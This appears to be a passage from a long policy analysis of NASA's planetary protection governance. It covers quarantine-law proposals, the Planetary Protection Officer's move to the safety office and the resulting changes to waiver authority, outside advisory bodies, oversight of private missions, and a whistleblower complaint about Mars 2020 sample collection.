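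The researchers called the choice a matter of judgement and gave practical reasons for it. NASA would have a clear duty, one chain of command could coordinate the precautions with the rest of the mission, and the necessary legislation would be simpler. They also thought that an agency that had managed so much else so well would probably manage this too.

The researchers acknowledged that the regulatory agencies had specialists in disease and infestation, long experience of running quarantines, and a professional tradition of protecting health and natural resources. Those aims were peripheral at NASA, and even if a statute imposed them, staff would adopt them "only through time and considerable effort". The researchers doubted that NASA could make the change in time for the next Mars missions.

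Such a statute would be harder to write today. In 2017 Pugel listed several bodies whose responsibilities might now overlap with NASA's on a sample-return mission. They include the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, neither of which existed when Apollo 11 flew, and the Department of Homeland Security.

### Robinson's version

Michaelsen and Mahoney credited the idea of centralisation to Robinson (1971), in *Earth Exposure to Extraterrestrial Trial Matter*. But the draft bill in Robinson's 1970 dissertation leaves much more power outside NASA than their design does.

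Under the bill, NASA's Administrator would write and enforce the quarantine rules. The rules would need the president's approval and would go through the normal public procedure, which NASA had bypassed in 1969. The Interagency Committee on Back Contamination would continue in a new form, with its own staff and appropriation. It would have one voting member each from Agriculture, Interior, Justice, State, the Department of Health, Education and Welfare, and the Academy. NASA is not on the list, although the president could add other executive agencies. The Committee on Space Research and the World Health Organization would send nonvoting members.

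In an emergency, the Administrator could impose quarantine procedures with only the president's approval, but the procedures could not last more than ten days without the committee's review and approval. Public health officials would have to approve NASA's quarantine inspectors. Anyone NASA detained could challenge the detention in court but would stay in quarantine during the case.

Robinson said he wanted to take the final decision away from "NASA, alone". He gave NASA the authority mainly because it controlled the missions and the quarantine facilities. He thought Congress might move the authority to the health or agriculture departments, or to a new independent bureau, if other countries came to play a larger part.

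The bill is unclear about whether the committee must consent to ordinary quarantine rules. Its text requires the committee's "advice", while Robinson's introduction refers to its "advice and consent". If only advice was necessary, the Administrator could ignore the committee as long as the president agreed. The committee's only firm power would then be to refuse once emergency measures had run for ten days, which could end a quarantine but not prolong one.

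### Does the conflict go away?

The best argument for centralisation is that engineers plan for their own requirements from the start. NASA's engineers treated the filter for the capsule's vent as an outsider's demand. If they had been responsible for keeping lunar dust out of the ocean, they might have set aside weight for the filter early, as they did for things the crew needed. NASA already protected its astronauts without the PHS having to tell it to.

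But protecting the crew was part of the mission. President Kennedy had promised to bring the astronauts home safely, and if they had died, everyone would have known that NASA had failed. A leaked organism might cause damage months later and far away, perhaps to a crop, and nobody might trace it to NASA. The agency's managers therefore had much stronger reasons of their own to protect the astronauts than to prevent that kind of damage.

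The study's theory also counts against its choice. If people in an organisation avoid admitting that their goals differ, putting the disagreement inside one organisation will make it harder to see. The heads of life sciences and manned space flight would still want different things. The study acknowledges that centralisation moves the job of balancing their goals from the president's level down to the Administrator's, but it does not address what happens to the one who loses. Its safeguard for project teams is that a specialist needs someone above the project to appeal to. The head of life sciences could appeal only to the Administrator, who would also be answering to Congress for the launch date. Unless the law protected the new office, a later Administrator could abolish it, as NASA abolished an earlier one in 1961.

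The United States had recently given up on a similar arrangement. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors, and from 1961 its regulatory staff reported directly to the commissioners. Even so, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over licensing, the AEC moved money from reactor safety research to a new type of reactor despite the regulatory staff's complaints. When tests in 1970 and 1971 suggested that emergency cooling systems might not work as designed, the AEC withheld the information even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) cited criticism of this "basic conflict" as a reason for separating the two jobs. President Ford signed the law that October (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

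NASA's conflict of interest would be sharper than the Atomic Energy Commission's in one way, because the commission mostly licensed other people's reactors, while NASA would be judging its own missions. But a separate reactor regulator had constant work, whereas a new agency that existed only to approve samples from other worlds might wait years between cases and lose its skills. This is a good reason to use the health and agriculture departments, whose staff deal with dangerous organisms every day, but it doesn't show that NASA should make the final decision.

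It is more useful to separate carrying out the precautions from approving them than to treat responsibility as a single thing, as Michaelsen and Mahoney did, to be placed in one agency or shared among several. Their case for NASA is strong for carrying out the precautions, since only NASA can build a filter into a capsule or plan a mission around a laboratory. It is weak for approving them, because an official needs to be able to refuse without depending on the people who want to launch. Robinson's bill came closer to dividing the work this way, although it should have made the committee's power to refuse explicit.

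NASA kept contamination control inside the agency, but without the law that either proposal called for. Robinson reported in 2010 that NASA had dropped its 1969 quarantine rule as "no longer necessary" and that there was still no quarantine legislation.

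## The Planetary Protection Officer: from the science directorate to the safety office

NASA has no quarantine law behind it, so its control of contamination rests on internal directives and one official, the Planetary Protection Officer (PPO). Until 2017 the PPO worked for the Science Mission Directorate, which also ran the planetary missions. The PPO now works for the Office of Safety and Mission Assurance (OSMA), which runs no missions. The move addressed an obvious conflict of interest. Over the same few years, the PPO also lost the right to refuse exceptions to the rules, a change that drew much less attention.

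### What the officer does

The work starts years before launch, when a mission gets a category. NASA's *Planetary Protection Provisions for Robotic Extraterrestrial Missions* (2011) set out five.

| Category | Mission | What the project must do |
|---|---|---|
| I | Any mission to a body of no direct interest for the origin of life | Nothing further |
| II | Any mission to a body of interest where contamination is very unlikely to spoil research | Paperwork |
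| III | A flyby or orbiter of a body where contamination could spoil research | Build the craft in cleanrooms, avoid a crash, sometimes kill microbes |
| IV | A lander or probe on such a body | The same, plus counts of microbes and sometimes sterilisation |
| V, unrestricted | A return from a body that scientists think lifeless | Nothing extra on the way home |
| V, restricted | A return from a body that might have life, such as Mars | Contain the samples and test them for hazards in a receiving laboratory |

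A mission's category determines most of its requirements. Under the 2011 rules the PPO could enter contractors' workshops, read their documents, swab the spacecraft independently and attend the launch. Reviews took place before the craft left for the launch site, about 90 days before launch, and again just before it flew. A restricted Earth return required three more reviews: before the craft left for Earth, before it was committed to a path that would hit the Earth, and before anyone released the samples.

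An older directive, NASA's *Biological Contamination Control for Outbound and Inbound Planetary Spacecraft* (NPD 8020.7G, 1999), required the PPO to certify these steps to both the head of science and NASA's Administrator. Among other things, the PPO had to confirm that NASA had considered the recommendations of the relevant regulatory agencies. The 1967 agreement had required about as much of NASA during Apollo.

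Most of the work is routine. *NASA Office of Planetary Protection Update and Status* (Benardini, Lalime et al., 2026) lists checks on ESCAPADE, a Mars mission, and a pre-launch report for Artemis II, a crewed flight around the Moon. It also reports that Juno, which orbits Jupiter, can no longer hit the moon Europa by accident.

The PPO has had the most influence by choosing numbers. Europa probably has an ocean under its ice, and NASA's Europa Clipper will fly as low as 25 kilometres above the surface. NASA required the chance of putting even one living Earth microbe into that water to stay below 1 in 10,000, a limit that goes back to rather arbitrary estimates from the early 1960s. The project's engineers built a model, which in simplified form is:

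P(contamination) = P(crash) × P(microbes survive) × P(survivors reach the ocean)

The PPO told the project to set the last term at 1, although the best estimate for the age of the ice was millions of years. If the PPO had accepted 0.01, for example, the project could have tolerated a 100 times higher chance of crashing with live microbes aboard. The PPO also wanted Europa protected forever, whereas an expert panel in 2012 had recommended 1,000 years.

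A committee of outside experts reported in the National Academies' *Summary and Assessment of the Current Process* (2018) that some planetary protection requirements reached projects by letter, email or word of mouth, and that some of these did not appear to have a solid scientific basis. Project staff did not think they were allowed to disagree. An office with no more than two civil servants could therefore tell a project costing about $2 billion what to assume, as long as nobody asked headquarters to settle the matter.

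### Inside the science directorate

The PPO was formerly in the science directorate because all missions to the planets belonged to that directorate. Planetary protection is the Administrator's responsibility, but the Administrator delegated it to the head of science. Under NPD 8020.7G, the head of science ran the policy and the PPO acted as that executive's "designee".

The same person therefore had to get a rover to Mars on time and within budget and make sure it was clean enough to go. That person also settled disputes between a project and the PPO, an arrangement the National Academies committee called an "inherent conflict of interest". In a three-year argument over the Mars 2020 rover, headquarters eventually sided with the project.

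NPD 8020.7G set separate requirements for crewed missions. The heads of the human spaceflight and technology directorates had to build the contamination rules into these missions and justify any exception to the Administrator through the head of science. This was a reasonable check because the head of science was not running the mission, although that executive might also have delayed or softened the request.

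The route did not cover robotic missions, which made up nearly all of the PPO's work. For those, the 2011 rules required a project to get the PPO's written approval for any deviation. A major deviation on a mission returning to Earth also needed the signature of the head of science, whose directorate would be flying the mission.

### How the office moved

In 2013 NASA's chief scientist, chief engineer and chief technologist reviewed the agency's advisory committees. They noticed that the PPO and its advisory subcommittee did not fit with the rest, and they recommended a closer look. Later Thomas Zurbuchen, the head of science and the executive who had the conflict of interest, asked the chief scientist's office whether the PPO was in the right place for NASA's future plans.

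On 23 May 2017 NASA officials explained the review to a National Academies committee. The review team included a planetary protection specialist and members from the science directorate and the offices of the chief scientist, the chief engineer and the safety chief. The health office joined when needed. The team considered leaving the planetary protection office in a directorate or moving it under the safety chief, the chief engineer or the chief health and medical officer. These three are NASA's technical authorities, who review missions without running them.

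The team accepted that planetary protection could be housed anywhere in NASA, but thought it differed from support services such as launches and communications because the PPO set requirements and checked that projects met them. Under a technical authority, the role would be more visible and stronger, and disputes would go through a procedure that projects already knew.

The case for choosing safety over the other two was weak. The team said any of the three would do, and recommended the safety office because it already handled similar work on orbital debris and meteoroids. The health office had a good claim to back contamination, where the feared harm is disease, but most of the PPO's work is keeping Earth microbes off machines, which is closer to quality control than to medicine. NASA's *Planetary Protection Provisions for Robotic Extraterrestrial Missions* (2021), which replaced the 2011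 rules, partly addresses the objection to choosing safety by having the safety chief consult the chief medical officer on public health and the chief engineer on containment.

Outsiders mostly approved of the move. A National Academies report had argued in 2009 that the PPO needed a place free of conflicts with science and missions, and the European Space Agency already kept its own officer in a safety department. John Rummel, a former PPO, called the move a good one in Scientific American's *As Space Becomes a Busy Place, NASA Bolsters Its Planet-Contamination Police*. Dirk Schulze-Makuch, an astrobiologist who thought NASA's rules could be too draconian, welcomed it because he hoped the new PPO would not put up "any unreasonable hurdles". Since people who wanted stricter rules and people who wanted looser ones both liked the move, at least one side had probably misjudged it.

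The main reservation came from the 2018 committee, which supported the move but thought the job might eventually belong in the Administrator's office, perhaps under the chief scientist. The committee expected future missions to require negotiations with aviation, health and environmental agencies, with other countries and across several parts of NASA. This placement would have brought the PPO closer to the Administrator, who can settle any dispute. But the chief scientist's role is mainly advisory and representative, while OSMA had staff at the field centres who could take over some of the inspecting from the PPO's very small office.

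The committee was also uneasy about the plan to split research from rule-making. A separate research manager would look for better ways to detect and remove microbes, but in 2018 NASA could not yet say where in the agency that person would work. The split should keep the PPO from favouring rules that create work for the PPO's own research programme. It could also leave the PPO without the money to find out whether a disputed requirement is necessary. The committee had already complained that projects sometimes knew more about contamination on their own missions than the PPO's office did.

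Accounts of the date differ because the move happened in stages:

- 17 May 2017: NASA officials wrote the decision memorandum, and the agency approved it on 22 May, the day before the briefing.
- July 2017: NASA announced the transfer publicly.
- 30 November 2017: responsibility for the policy passed from the head of science to the safety chief.
- February 2018: Lisa Pratt, an astrobiologist from Indiana University, started as PPO in the safety office.

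NASA announced the move in July 2017, and it took effect on 30 November. Updating the rules took much longer. In The Space Review's *A new era of planetary protection*, Pratt guessed that it would take about two years to fit planetary protection into the safety office's procedures. The new procedural rules came out in September 2021, and Seasly (2022) still listed NPD 8020.7G, which put the head of science in charge, among NASA's current policies.

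### Technical Authority

The PPO joined a system that grew out of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts aboard. That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) recommended an independent authority to control the shuttle's technical requirements and all waivers to them. Until then, the managers responsible for keeping the shuttle flying could also waive its requirements.

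The board wanted this authority to be the only body that could grant waivers. According to the recommendations that Spaceflight Now published, it would also decide what counted as an anomaly, independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch, and receive its funding directly from NASA headquarters.

NASA first placed technical authority in the chief engineer's office, outside the shuttle programme's chain of command, according to a task group's findings on SpaceRef. It later extended that authority to all its programmes and divided it among engineering, safety and health. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes two kinds of authority, both of which run down from the Administrator. Programmatic authority passes through the mission directorates to programme and project managers. Institutional authority includes the three technical authorities, which have their own people at each level.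 A safety official assigned to a project therefore answers to other safety officials, while the project manager answers to the directorate.

If a project manager and a safety official cannot agree, the matter goes to the next level up in each line of authority. It keeps going up until it is resolved or reaches the Administrator, who is in charge of both lines. Individuals can also start the process. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQ's* defines a dissenting opinion as a disagreement that someone thinks is important enough for higher managers to review and specifically asks NASA to record and resolve.

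Separate funding is supposed to protect the technical authorities from the projects they review. In 2018, NASA's Mission Support Council, which decides how the agency runs its support functions, reassessed the system and kept its independent funding (NASA 2018).

The officer's move to the safety office is an improvement on reporting to the head of the missions. But the final decision still belongs to the Administrator, who answers to the president and Congress for launch dates, and the project manager remains responsible for the mission's success. A technical authority can make top managers hear and answer an objection, but they can still reject it.

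### A refused waiver, under the old rules and the new

Suppose a NASA project is building a lander to bring back rocks from Mars, a mission classed as a restricted Earth return. The rules call for baking a seal on the sample container to kill microbes. The engineers fear heat will weaken the seal and ask to clean it with a chemical instead. The PPO thinks they have not shown that the chemical works, and says no.

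Under the 2011 rules, the project would have sent a written request for a deviation through its programme managers, and the PPO would have answered in writing. No deviation was valid without the PPO's written approval. A major change would also have needed the head of science's signature, but that signature could not replace the PPO's.

The PPO held this formal veto as the designee of the head of science, who also settled disputes and needed the lander to fly. The project could have appealed first to that executive, who could overrule the PPO, and then to the Administrator.

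NASA loosened the wording in March 2017, shortly before it approved the move. Zurbuchen, as head of science, signed the interim edition of *Planetary Protection Provisions for Robotic Extraterrestrial Missions* (2017). Under it, a deviation needed the PPO's written "concurrence" and the approval of the head of science, but another clause still required the PPO's own approval. Elsewhere, the PPO only recommended that the head of science approve a project's documents, or declined to concur. The drafters seem to have only partly changed the PPO's role from deciding to advising.

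Under the 2021 rules, the engineers would probably start by arguing that they needed no waiver at all, because projects may use another method if the PPO verifies that it meets the requirement. If the PPO refused to verify the chemical, they would have to ask for relief from the requirement itself. NASA's *Requesting Relief from Agency Mission Assurance Requirements* (2021) sets out the steps:

1. The project writes down the requirement, the reasons for departing from it, the change in risk to the public and to planetary environments, and what it will do instead. It includes the findings of its safety official.
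2. The head of the mission directorate, here the head of science, submits the request.
3. The safety chief decides, after consulting the Administrator and others "as appropriate". For most safety requirements the chief leaves the decision to officials on the project, but not for planetary protection.

These steps do not mention the PPO, although the 2021 rules make the PPO the safety chief's adviser on all planetary protection matters. If the chief agrees with the PPO and rejects the request, the head of science cannot grant it but can take the dispute to the Administrator. If the chief grants the request, the PPO cannot block it. The PPO could still file a dissenting opinion, but that means going above the safety chief, who is the PPO's boss.

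| | 2011 rules | March 2017 interim rules | 2021 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assigns the category? | PPO, with the head of science certifying sample returns | PPO, in a document that the head of science approves | Head of the mission directorate, if the PPO or the safety chief concurs |
| Who decides on an exception? | PPO, plus the head of science for major changes on return missions | Head of science, with the PPO's concurrence | Safety chief |
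| What does the PPO's refusal do? | Blocks the exception | Blocks it, although the text is inconsistent | Advises the safety chief |
| Who can overrule the PPO? | Head of science, then the Administrator | Head of science, then the Administrator | Safety chief, then the Administrator |

NASA has moved the veto from the PPO, a specialist whose boss had a conflict of interest, to the safety chief, a generalist whose boss does not. The current arrangement is probably stronger when a dispute reaches headquarters, because the safety chief does not need the lander to fly. It is weaker when the PPO would otherwise have settled the dispute, since the Europa Clipper engineers had treated the PPO's decisions as final. Much now depends on who the safety chief is and how much of the PPO's advice that person takes.

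The example also shows where the general procedure fits back contamination badly. When a waiver would put people at risk, the request must include formal agreement from the "actual risk taker(s)" or their representative. That makes sense for a shuttle crew, but if a leaking seal might release a Martian organism, the risk takers are everyone on Earth, and nobody on a NASA project can agree on their behalf. The 2017 briefing proposed letting the safety chief accept risk for the public "at low levels", while reporting all public risk to the Administrator. This would at least establish who accepts the risk, though the slides do not define a low level.

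NASA cannot waive federal regulations, but this protects the public only where such regulations exist. For a restricted return, the 2021 rules also call for a separate process with other federal agencies under PD/NSC-25, the 1977 successor to President Kennedy's memorandum on risky experiments. The head of the mission directorate negotiates that process in coordination with the safety chief and the PPO, so the directorate seeking the samples has a large part in designing the outside check on its own mission.

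### The office in 2026

The PPO is Nick Benardini. In March 2026, *Office of Planetary Protection Update* (Benardini, Lalime and Spry, 2026) listed two colleagues: Erin Lalime, the acting deputy, and Andy Spry, a senior scientist from an outside firm, BQMI. *NASA Planetary Protection Handbook* (Seasly, Benardini and colleagues, 2025) listed the same three people in April 2025, when Lalime was already "acting". The office can draw on safety staff at the field centres, but its core seems to be about as small as it was before the move.

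The office had about $2 million to $2.5 million a year from 2006 to 2017, according to the last detailed budget figures, which come from the National Academies committee. Roughly half of that went to research grants. The committee thought planetary protection research needed a few tens of millions of dollars, because complying with the rules accounts for about a tenth of a mission's cost. It noted that projects had been paying for their own studies and building their own models instead.

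*NASA's Planetary Protection Program to Assure Mission Safety and Success* (Benardini, Seasly and Spry, 2022) reports that the office had a dedicated budget in 2022 but does not give the amount. The office had secured the money through a board that coordinates priorities across the mission directorates, mainly for the Moon and Mars programme. The 2021 rules also require the head of each mission directorate to provide the resources for complying with planetary protection requirements, including for the PPO's oversight. The directorates therefore still influence the regulator's funding, even though the PPO no longer reports to one of them. This falls short of the Columbia board's idea of funding straight from headquarters.

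The rules are changing. By January 2026 NASA had cancelled its 2020 interim directive on contamination from human missions to Mars. In March the office was planning to extend the robotic rules to crewed missions and hoped to have a draft for internal review in about four to six months. The robotic rules' printed expiry date, 24 September 2026, has since passed, but they may still be in force. The 2011 edition had a printed expiry date of April 2016, and NASA did not formally cancel it until 2021.

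Crewed flights to Mars will test the office more than any robotic mission has. Astronauts cannot be sterilized with heat as spacecraft parts can, and Pratt said in 2018 that keeping human microbes from spreading on Mars would be difficult whatever people intended. The office's January 2026 slides included the line "Moon-to-Mars is our #1 priority!" That is an odd slogan for a regulator, and it is hard to imagine the Public Health Service adopting one like it in 1969, though it may just mean that crewed missions create the most work.

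NASA reorganised its headquarters on 22 May 2026, merging its two human spaceflight directorates and combining space technology with aeronautics, according to SpaceNews' *NASA unveils sweeping reorganization*. The announced changes did not include OSMA, so the PPO's place in the agency appears unchanged. But the PPO now deals with fewer, larger directorates, and a single executive is responsible for all human spaceflight. That should make it easier to agree on one set of requirements for crews, but it could also make disputes harder for the PPO to win.

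The more direct change for the PPO came in August, when NASA named Nathan Vassberg as safety chief. Vassberg had been acting chief since December 2025, according to a memo that NASA Watch published. He now decides whether to grant the kind of waiver in the example. He has spent about three decades at NASA, mostly in safety jobs on the space station, commercial crew flights and, most recently, the Moon to Mars programme. He rose through safety rather than mission management, which is the separation the Columbia board wanted. But his experience is in crew safety, so he will presumably rely heavily on the PPO on questions about microbes. NASA's leaders chose him, and no law prevents them from replacing him.

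Another change announced in May could affect how well the rules bind spacecraft builders. NASA will invite competing bids to run the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, which built the Mars 2020 rover and which Caltech has always managed. Because the laboratory is a contractor, NASA's planetary protection rules apply to it only as far as its contract specifies. The current contract expires at the end of fiscal year 2028, and the next one will have to include those terms.

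The PPO has little authority over private missions. The Federal Aviation Administration can ask NASA to review a company's launch, but the PPO then gives technical advice based on information the company volunteers. In February 2018, the month Pratt started, SpaceX launched a Tesla sports car into an orbit that crosses the path of Mars. NASA had supported the launch without a planetary protection plan in place, and Pratt later said that it had "sort of slipped through our fingers".

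## Advice and review from outside NASA, and the Mars 2020 complaint

Every official who rules on a planetary protection waiver works for NASA. Under a 1977 directive, the president is the only person outside the agency who can formally stop a government mission because of what it might bring back.

### The White House review

The Carter White House issued Presidential Directive/NSC-25 on 14 December 1977 to replace President Kennedy's memorandum on risky experiments. Locke, Cavanaugh and colleagues (2019), in *Towards the Development of a National Planetary Protection Policy*, a study for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), describe how it works:

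1. The agency that wants to run an experiment assesses whether it could "significantly affect the quality of the human environment". This builds on the environmental impact statement that the National Environmental Policy Act already requires.
2. The agency gives its analysis to the director of OSTP.
3. The director consults the chairman of the Council on Environmental Quality, another White House body.
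4. The director makes a recommendation to the president.
5. Either the president or the head of the agency approves the experiment, depending on how serious its effects could be.

If the possible effects are modest, the final decision can go back to the agency that made the request. The decision on a restricted Earth return from Mars would presumably go to the president, because nobody can rule out serious harm.

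In practice, NASA has made the initial decision about whether the directive applies. None of the sample returns flown before 2019 went through the process, because NASA judged that material from bodies thought lifeless fell below the threshold. That judgement was sensible for comet dust and solar wind, but NASA was judging its own missions. The directive also covers only "experiments". Locke and colleagues were unsure how broadly to read that word, but thought a Mars sample return would probably count.

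The directive treated nuclear material more thoroughly. An interagency panel of safety specialists reviewed the risks of launches carrying it, and a 2019 presidential memorandum has since given those launches their own process. There is no such panel for organisms from other worlds. Locke and colleagues note that no standing body has replaced the Interagency Committee on Back Contamination (ICBC) of the Apollo years, so OSTP's director would have to find biologists for each case.

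### NASA's own advisory committee

For a while NASA had a partial substitute for independent oversight. In 1997 a National Academies panel on Mars sample return advised NASA to set up a body of experts, including people from the relevant government agencies, well before any launch. NASA later chartered a planetary protection advisory committee whose members included liaisons from other federal agencies.

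A liaison could not block anything, but a health or agriculture official who attended regularly would hear about a Mars mission while it was still a plan and could warn the home department. Briggs Phillips had done roughly the same for the Public Health Service in Houston, though with daily access. The committee later lost its agency liaisons. By 2013 it was a subcommittee within the NASA Advisory Council, and it ended in 2016.

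The timing was poor because over the next four years NASA moved the Planetary Protection Officer (PPO) to the safety office, changed who could grant exceptions, and built and launched the Mars 2020 rover. During that time it had no standing group of outside experts on planetary protection.

In 2012 the NASA Advisory Council warned that the agency had no proper requirements for human missions to Mars, which put its plans out of line with its own rules. In 2019, according to Locke and colleagues, NASA still had only the outline of a policy.

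The National Academies had a similar experience with some of their advice, although they had written more than 27 reports on planetary protection by then. NASA measures how clean a spacecraft is by swabbing it, growing the hardiest bacteria in dishes for 72 hours and counting the colonies. Fewer than 1 percent of the microbes in a population form colonies. In 2006 the Academies recommended switching to faster genetic methods for missions launching from 2016. Thirteen years later NASA still relied on colony counts. Interviewees told Locke and colleagues that newer techniques had not received enough money or the PPO's certification, and that none had yet matched the old test on such clean surfaces.

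In 2012 another Academies panel said that nobody could defend the probability calculations for icy moons such as Europa, and proposed a series of yes-or-no questions instead. NASA and COSPAR declined because, they said, the questions also depended on probabilities. That objection was fair, and they did at least give a reason. An adviser with no power to stop a mission would gain a good deal from a rule requiring NASA to give written reasons for each recommendation it rejects.

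### A review board and the Academies

The 2018 National Academies committee that supported the PPO's move to the safety office also recommended, in *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes*, that NASA restore an independent advisory body. Its own membership shows the range of people who could serve on such a body. Joseph Alexander, a space policy consultant, chaired the committee, and the members included a retired Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) engineer, a former astronaut, legal specialists, and a retired Environmental Protection Agency official. Several had worked for NASA or its contractors, but few still depended on NASA for their careers.

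In 2019 the head of NASA's Science Mission Directorate convened a temporary board, the Planetary Protection Independent Review Board, led by the planetary scientist Alan Stern, to consider whether the guidelines had become outdated. The letter asking the Academies to check the board's work, reprinted in the *Assessment of the Report of NASA's Planetary Protection Independent Review Board*, mentions companies' growing interest in Mars and other bodies.

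In November 2017 NASA moved responsibility for its planetary protection policy to the safety chief, because the head of science had an interest in getting missions launched. Oddly, the head of science then commissioned the review of the rules two years later. The board's members were outsiders, and there is no reason to think they wrote what they were told to, but whoever picks the members and the question has a lot of influence over the answer.

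NASA published the board's report in October 2019. The board leaned towards lighter rules and proposed that NASA consider easing the categories for much of the Moon and parts of Mars. It also wanted the PPO to keep up with new science and use it to simplify compliance, and accepted that the office would probably need more money to do this. In July 2020 NASA issued interim directives on the Moon and on human missions to Mars.

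The Academies' review of the board's work, published on 24 April 2020, again called for standing, independent advice. This was especially important for back contamination, because a board that meets for a few months cannot follow a sample return mission through a decade of design.

NASA now gets outside advice on planetary protection from the Committee on Planetary Protection, a standing committee of the National Academies. One of its early reports, *Evaluation of Bioburden Requirements for Mars Missions* (2021), found that NASA could relax the limits on bioburden, the number of microbes on a spacecraft, for some missions to parts of Mars.

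The committee does well on some of the six parts of independence. The Academies choose its members, and NASA cannot dismiss them. It also gets information directly. The PPO's office briefed it in April 2025, and a JPL engineer explained the plans for Mars samples that December. But it has no legal power, NASA pays for its reports under contract, and studies of this kind answer questions the sponsor has agreed to. The committee can give NASA useful criticism, but only if NASA asks the right question.

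### Private missions

None of these bodies has authority over a company that flies to Mars on its own. Locke and colleagues found that NASA has no legal mandate to make private missions follow its planetary protection rules. The 1977 directive does not cover those missions either, because it concerns experiments the government undertakes.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires the United States to give private space activities "authorization and continuing supervision", but Congress has not said which agency should supervise a company once its spacecraft is beyond Earth orbit. It is unclear whether the Department of Transportation, whose Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches, can impose planetary protection conditions that last for the whole mission. Its power over return to Earth is clearer, because a company also needs a licence to re-enter. In 2023 the FAA refused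 one to Varda, a firm that makes drugs in orbit, and its capsule stayed up until February 2024. A capsule carrying Martian soil would also need a re-entry licence, but the FAA has no staff of its own to assess an unknown microbe.

NASA has more influence where it is the customer. Benardini and colleagues reported in April 2025 that three lunar missions had filed their planetary protection reports through the FAA's payload review. Two were commercial landers, built by Firefly and Intuitive Machines, that carried NASA instruments. The companies' comments led the office to revise its form for listing organic materials. This cooperation is probably effective for the Moon, where the rules require little more than paperwork, but it doesn't show much about what would happen if NASA told a company funding its own mission that it could not land where it wanted.

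Some companies would resist. Private-sector representatives told Locke and colleagues that they disagreed with the policy's aims and didn't think it applied to them. One said it could add 40 percent to the cost of a mission, compared with estimates of 3 to 14 percent for Mars projects generally. Forward and back contamination should be considered separately, because a company can reasonably ask why it should pay to protect other people's experiments on Mars but has a much weaker complaint about paying to protect everyone else on Earth.

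There are three ways to close the gap, each with a drawback:

| Route | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| An existing regulator writes a rule | Settles the matter at the lowest level possible | Slow, and the agency may need direction from above |
| The president issues guidance | Makes consultation between agencies easier | Cannot give an agency powers that Congress has withheld |
| Congress passes a law | Gives one agency clear authority in space | Hard to start, and the new duty needs funding |

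The White House's *National Strategy for Planetary Protection* (2021), which the first Trump administration completed in December 2020, calls for the government to consult companies, develop guidelines for them, and create a "Restricted Return Program" to protect the Earth from whatever a sample might contain. The strategy binds nobody outside the executive branch, and guidelines do not give the PPO power to refuse anything.

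### The Mars 2020 complaint

Mars 2020 was a government mission, so the rules applied to it. Its rover, Perseverance, left Earth in July 2020 and has been sealing cores of Martian rock in tubes for a later mission to fetch. A former PPO, whom NASA had removed from the post in 2017, told the US Office of Special Counsel that the mission was collecting these samples for return without the oversight that the rules required. The complainant's name is redacted in the public file.

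The Office of Special Counsel is an independent federal agency that takes disclosures of wrongdoing from government employees. If a disclosure seems substantially likely to be true, the Special Counsel sends it to the head of the agency concerned, who must investigate and report in writing. The Office does not investigate disclosures itself. The person who made the disclosure can comment on the report. The Special Counsel then decides whether the report contains what the law requires and whether its findings appear reasonable, and sends the file to the president and Congress.

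The file contains NASA's investigation report, a reply from October 2022, and the Special Counsel's conclusion. The procedure made NASA answer a specific charge on the record, which no advisory committee could do. But NASA was investigating itself, and the final test, whether its report appeared reasonable, is weak. Meeting that test would not establish that the mission had followed every rule. The rover would also have kept drilling if the Special Counsel had ruled that the report did not appear reasonable.

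The allegation depends on when a sample return begins. One can argue that Perseverance is not a return mission because it fills tubes but cannot send them to Earth, so the full review should come before the launch of the spacecraft that will carry them. This argument works fairly well for containment. Under the plan that Clement (2025) set out for JPL in *A case-based approach to backward planetary protection compliance*, a second lander would put the tubes into a separate container and keep the container's outside clean. Engineers could still strengthen that container after the rover had finished its work.

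It works badly for the contents of the tubes. NASA's policy calls for strict cleanliness on the way out so that Earth microbes do not turn up in the samples later as false signs of life. Nobody can fix this contamination afterwards. If staff in a receiving laboratory grew a microbe from a Martian core, they would have to decide whether it had come from Earth, and the ICBC's plan for such a case depended on good records of what was on the spacecraft before launch. A contaminated tube could keep harmless rocks in containment for years, or tempt tired staff to dismiss a real Martian organism as contamination. The complaint was therefore right to treat sample collection as part of the return, whatever one thinks of NASA's conduct.

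The complainant may have been bitter about losing the post, and headquarters had already sided with the project in a long dispute over the same rover. But few people knew the requirements better. Someone with that knowledge had to raise the matter as a former planetary protection officer, through an agency that mostly handles personnel cases, which is a poor sign for the officer's security in the job.

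### Should there be a new interagency committee?

The former PPO proposed a new interagency committee to oversee sample return. The idea goes back to the Space Science Board's 1960 resolution, and much of the case for it is still that the departments of Health and Agriculture have quarantine experience that NASA lacks.

Locke and colleagues' interviews with more than 50 people in and around the field give some support to the proposal. They heard concern that scientists outside astrobiology, along with experts in biosafety and biosecurity, had too little say in decisions. No one they interviewed saw a gap in the top-level rules for restricted returns, but they had not reviewed those rules systematically, and they called an outside review by biosafety experts "critical" before any Mars samples came back. Nuclear launches also offer a precedent, since a panel from several agencies reviews rockets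 carrying plutonium, and it is hard to see why an unknown organism should not get a similar review.

There are decent arguments against also requiring a committee's approval. The White House process already exists, and Locke and colleagues point out that every approval point adds cost and delay. A committee might also sit idle for years between missions. The Apollo committee, which NASA only had to consult, is not an encouraging model.

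The last objection is an argument against a weak committee more than against having one. A new committee would need the power to withhold consent and funding that does not come through NASA, and it would need to start work while the spacecraft is still being designed. The idle years are a difficulty, but a small permanent staff could use them to run rehearsals and study how often the tests miss a known microbe, which nobody did properly before Apollo.

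Locke and colleagues suggest a more modest alternative, a subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the government. The subcommittee would be a neutral place to write policy and could weigh interests besides science. It would be easier to create because it needs no law, but also easier to ignore or abolish. Writing policy is also a different job from inspecting a seal and rejecting it.

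A stricter proposal would not need a committee for now. Some people told Locke and colleagues that nothing should come back from a world that might harbour life until scientists have shown that life there is unlikely or harmless. This would remove most of the risk but would delay the samples that might answer the question. The rule is probably too strict for a few sealed tubes going to a good laboratory, but it deserves more attention than it gets for astronauts, who cannot be sealed or sterilised.

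### Where Mars sample return stands

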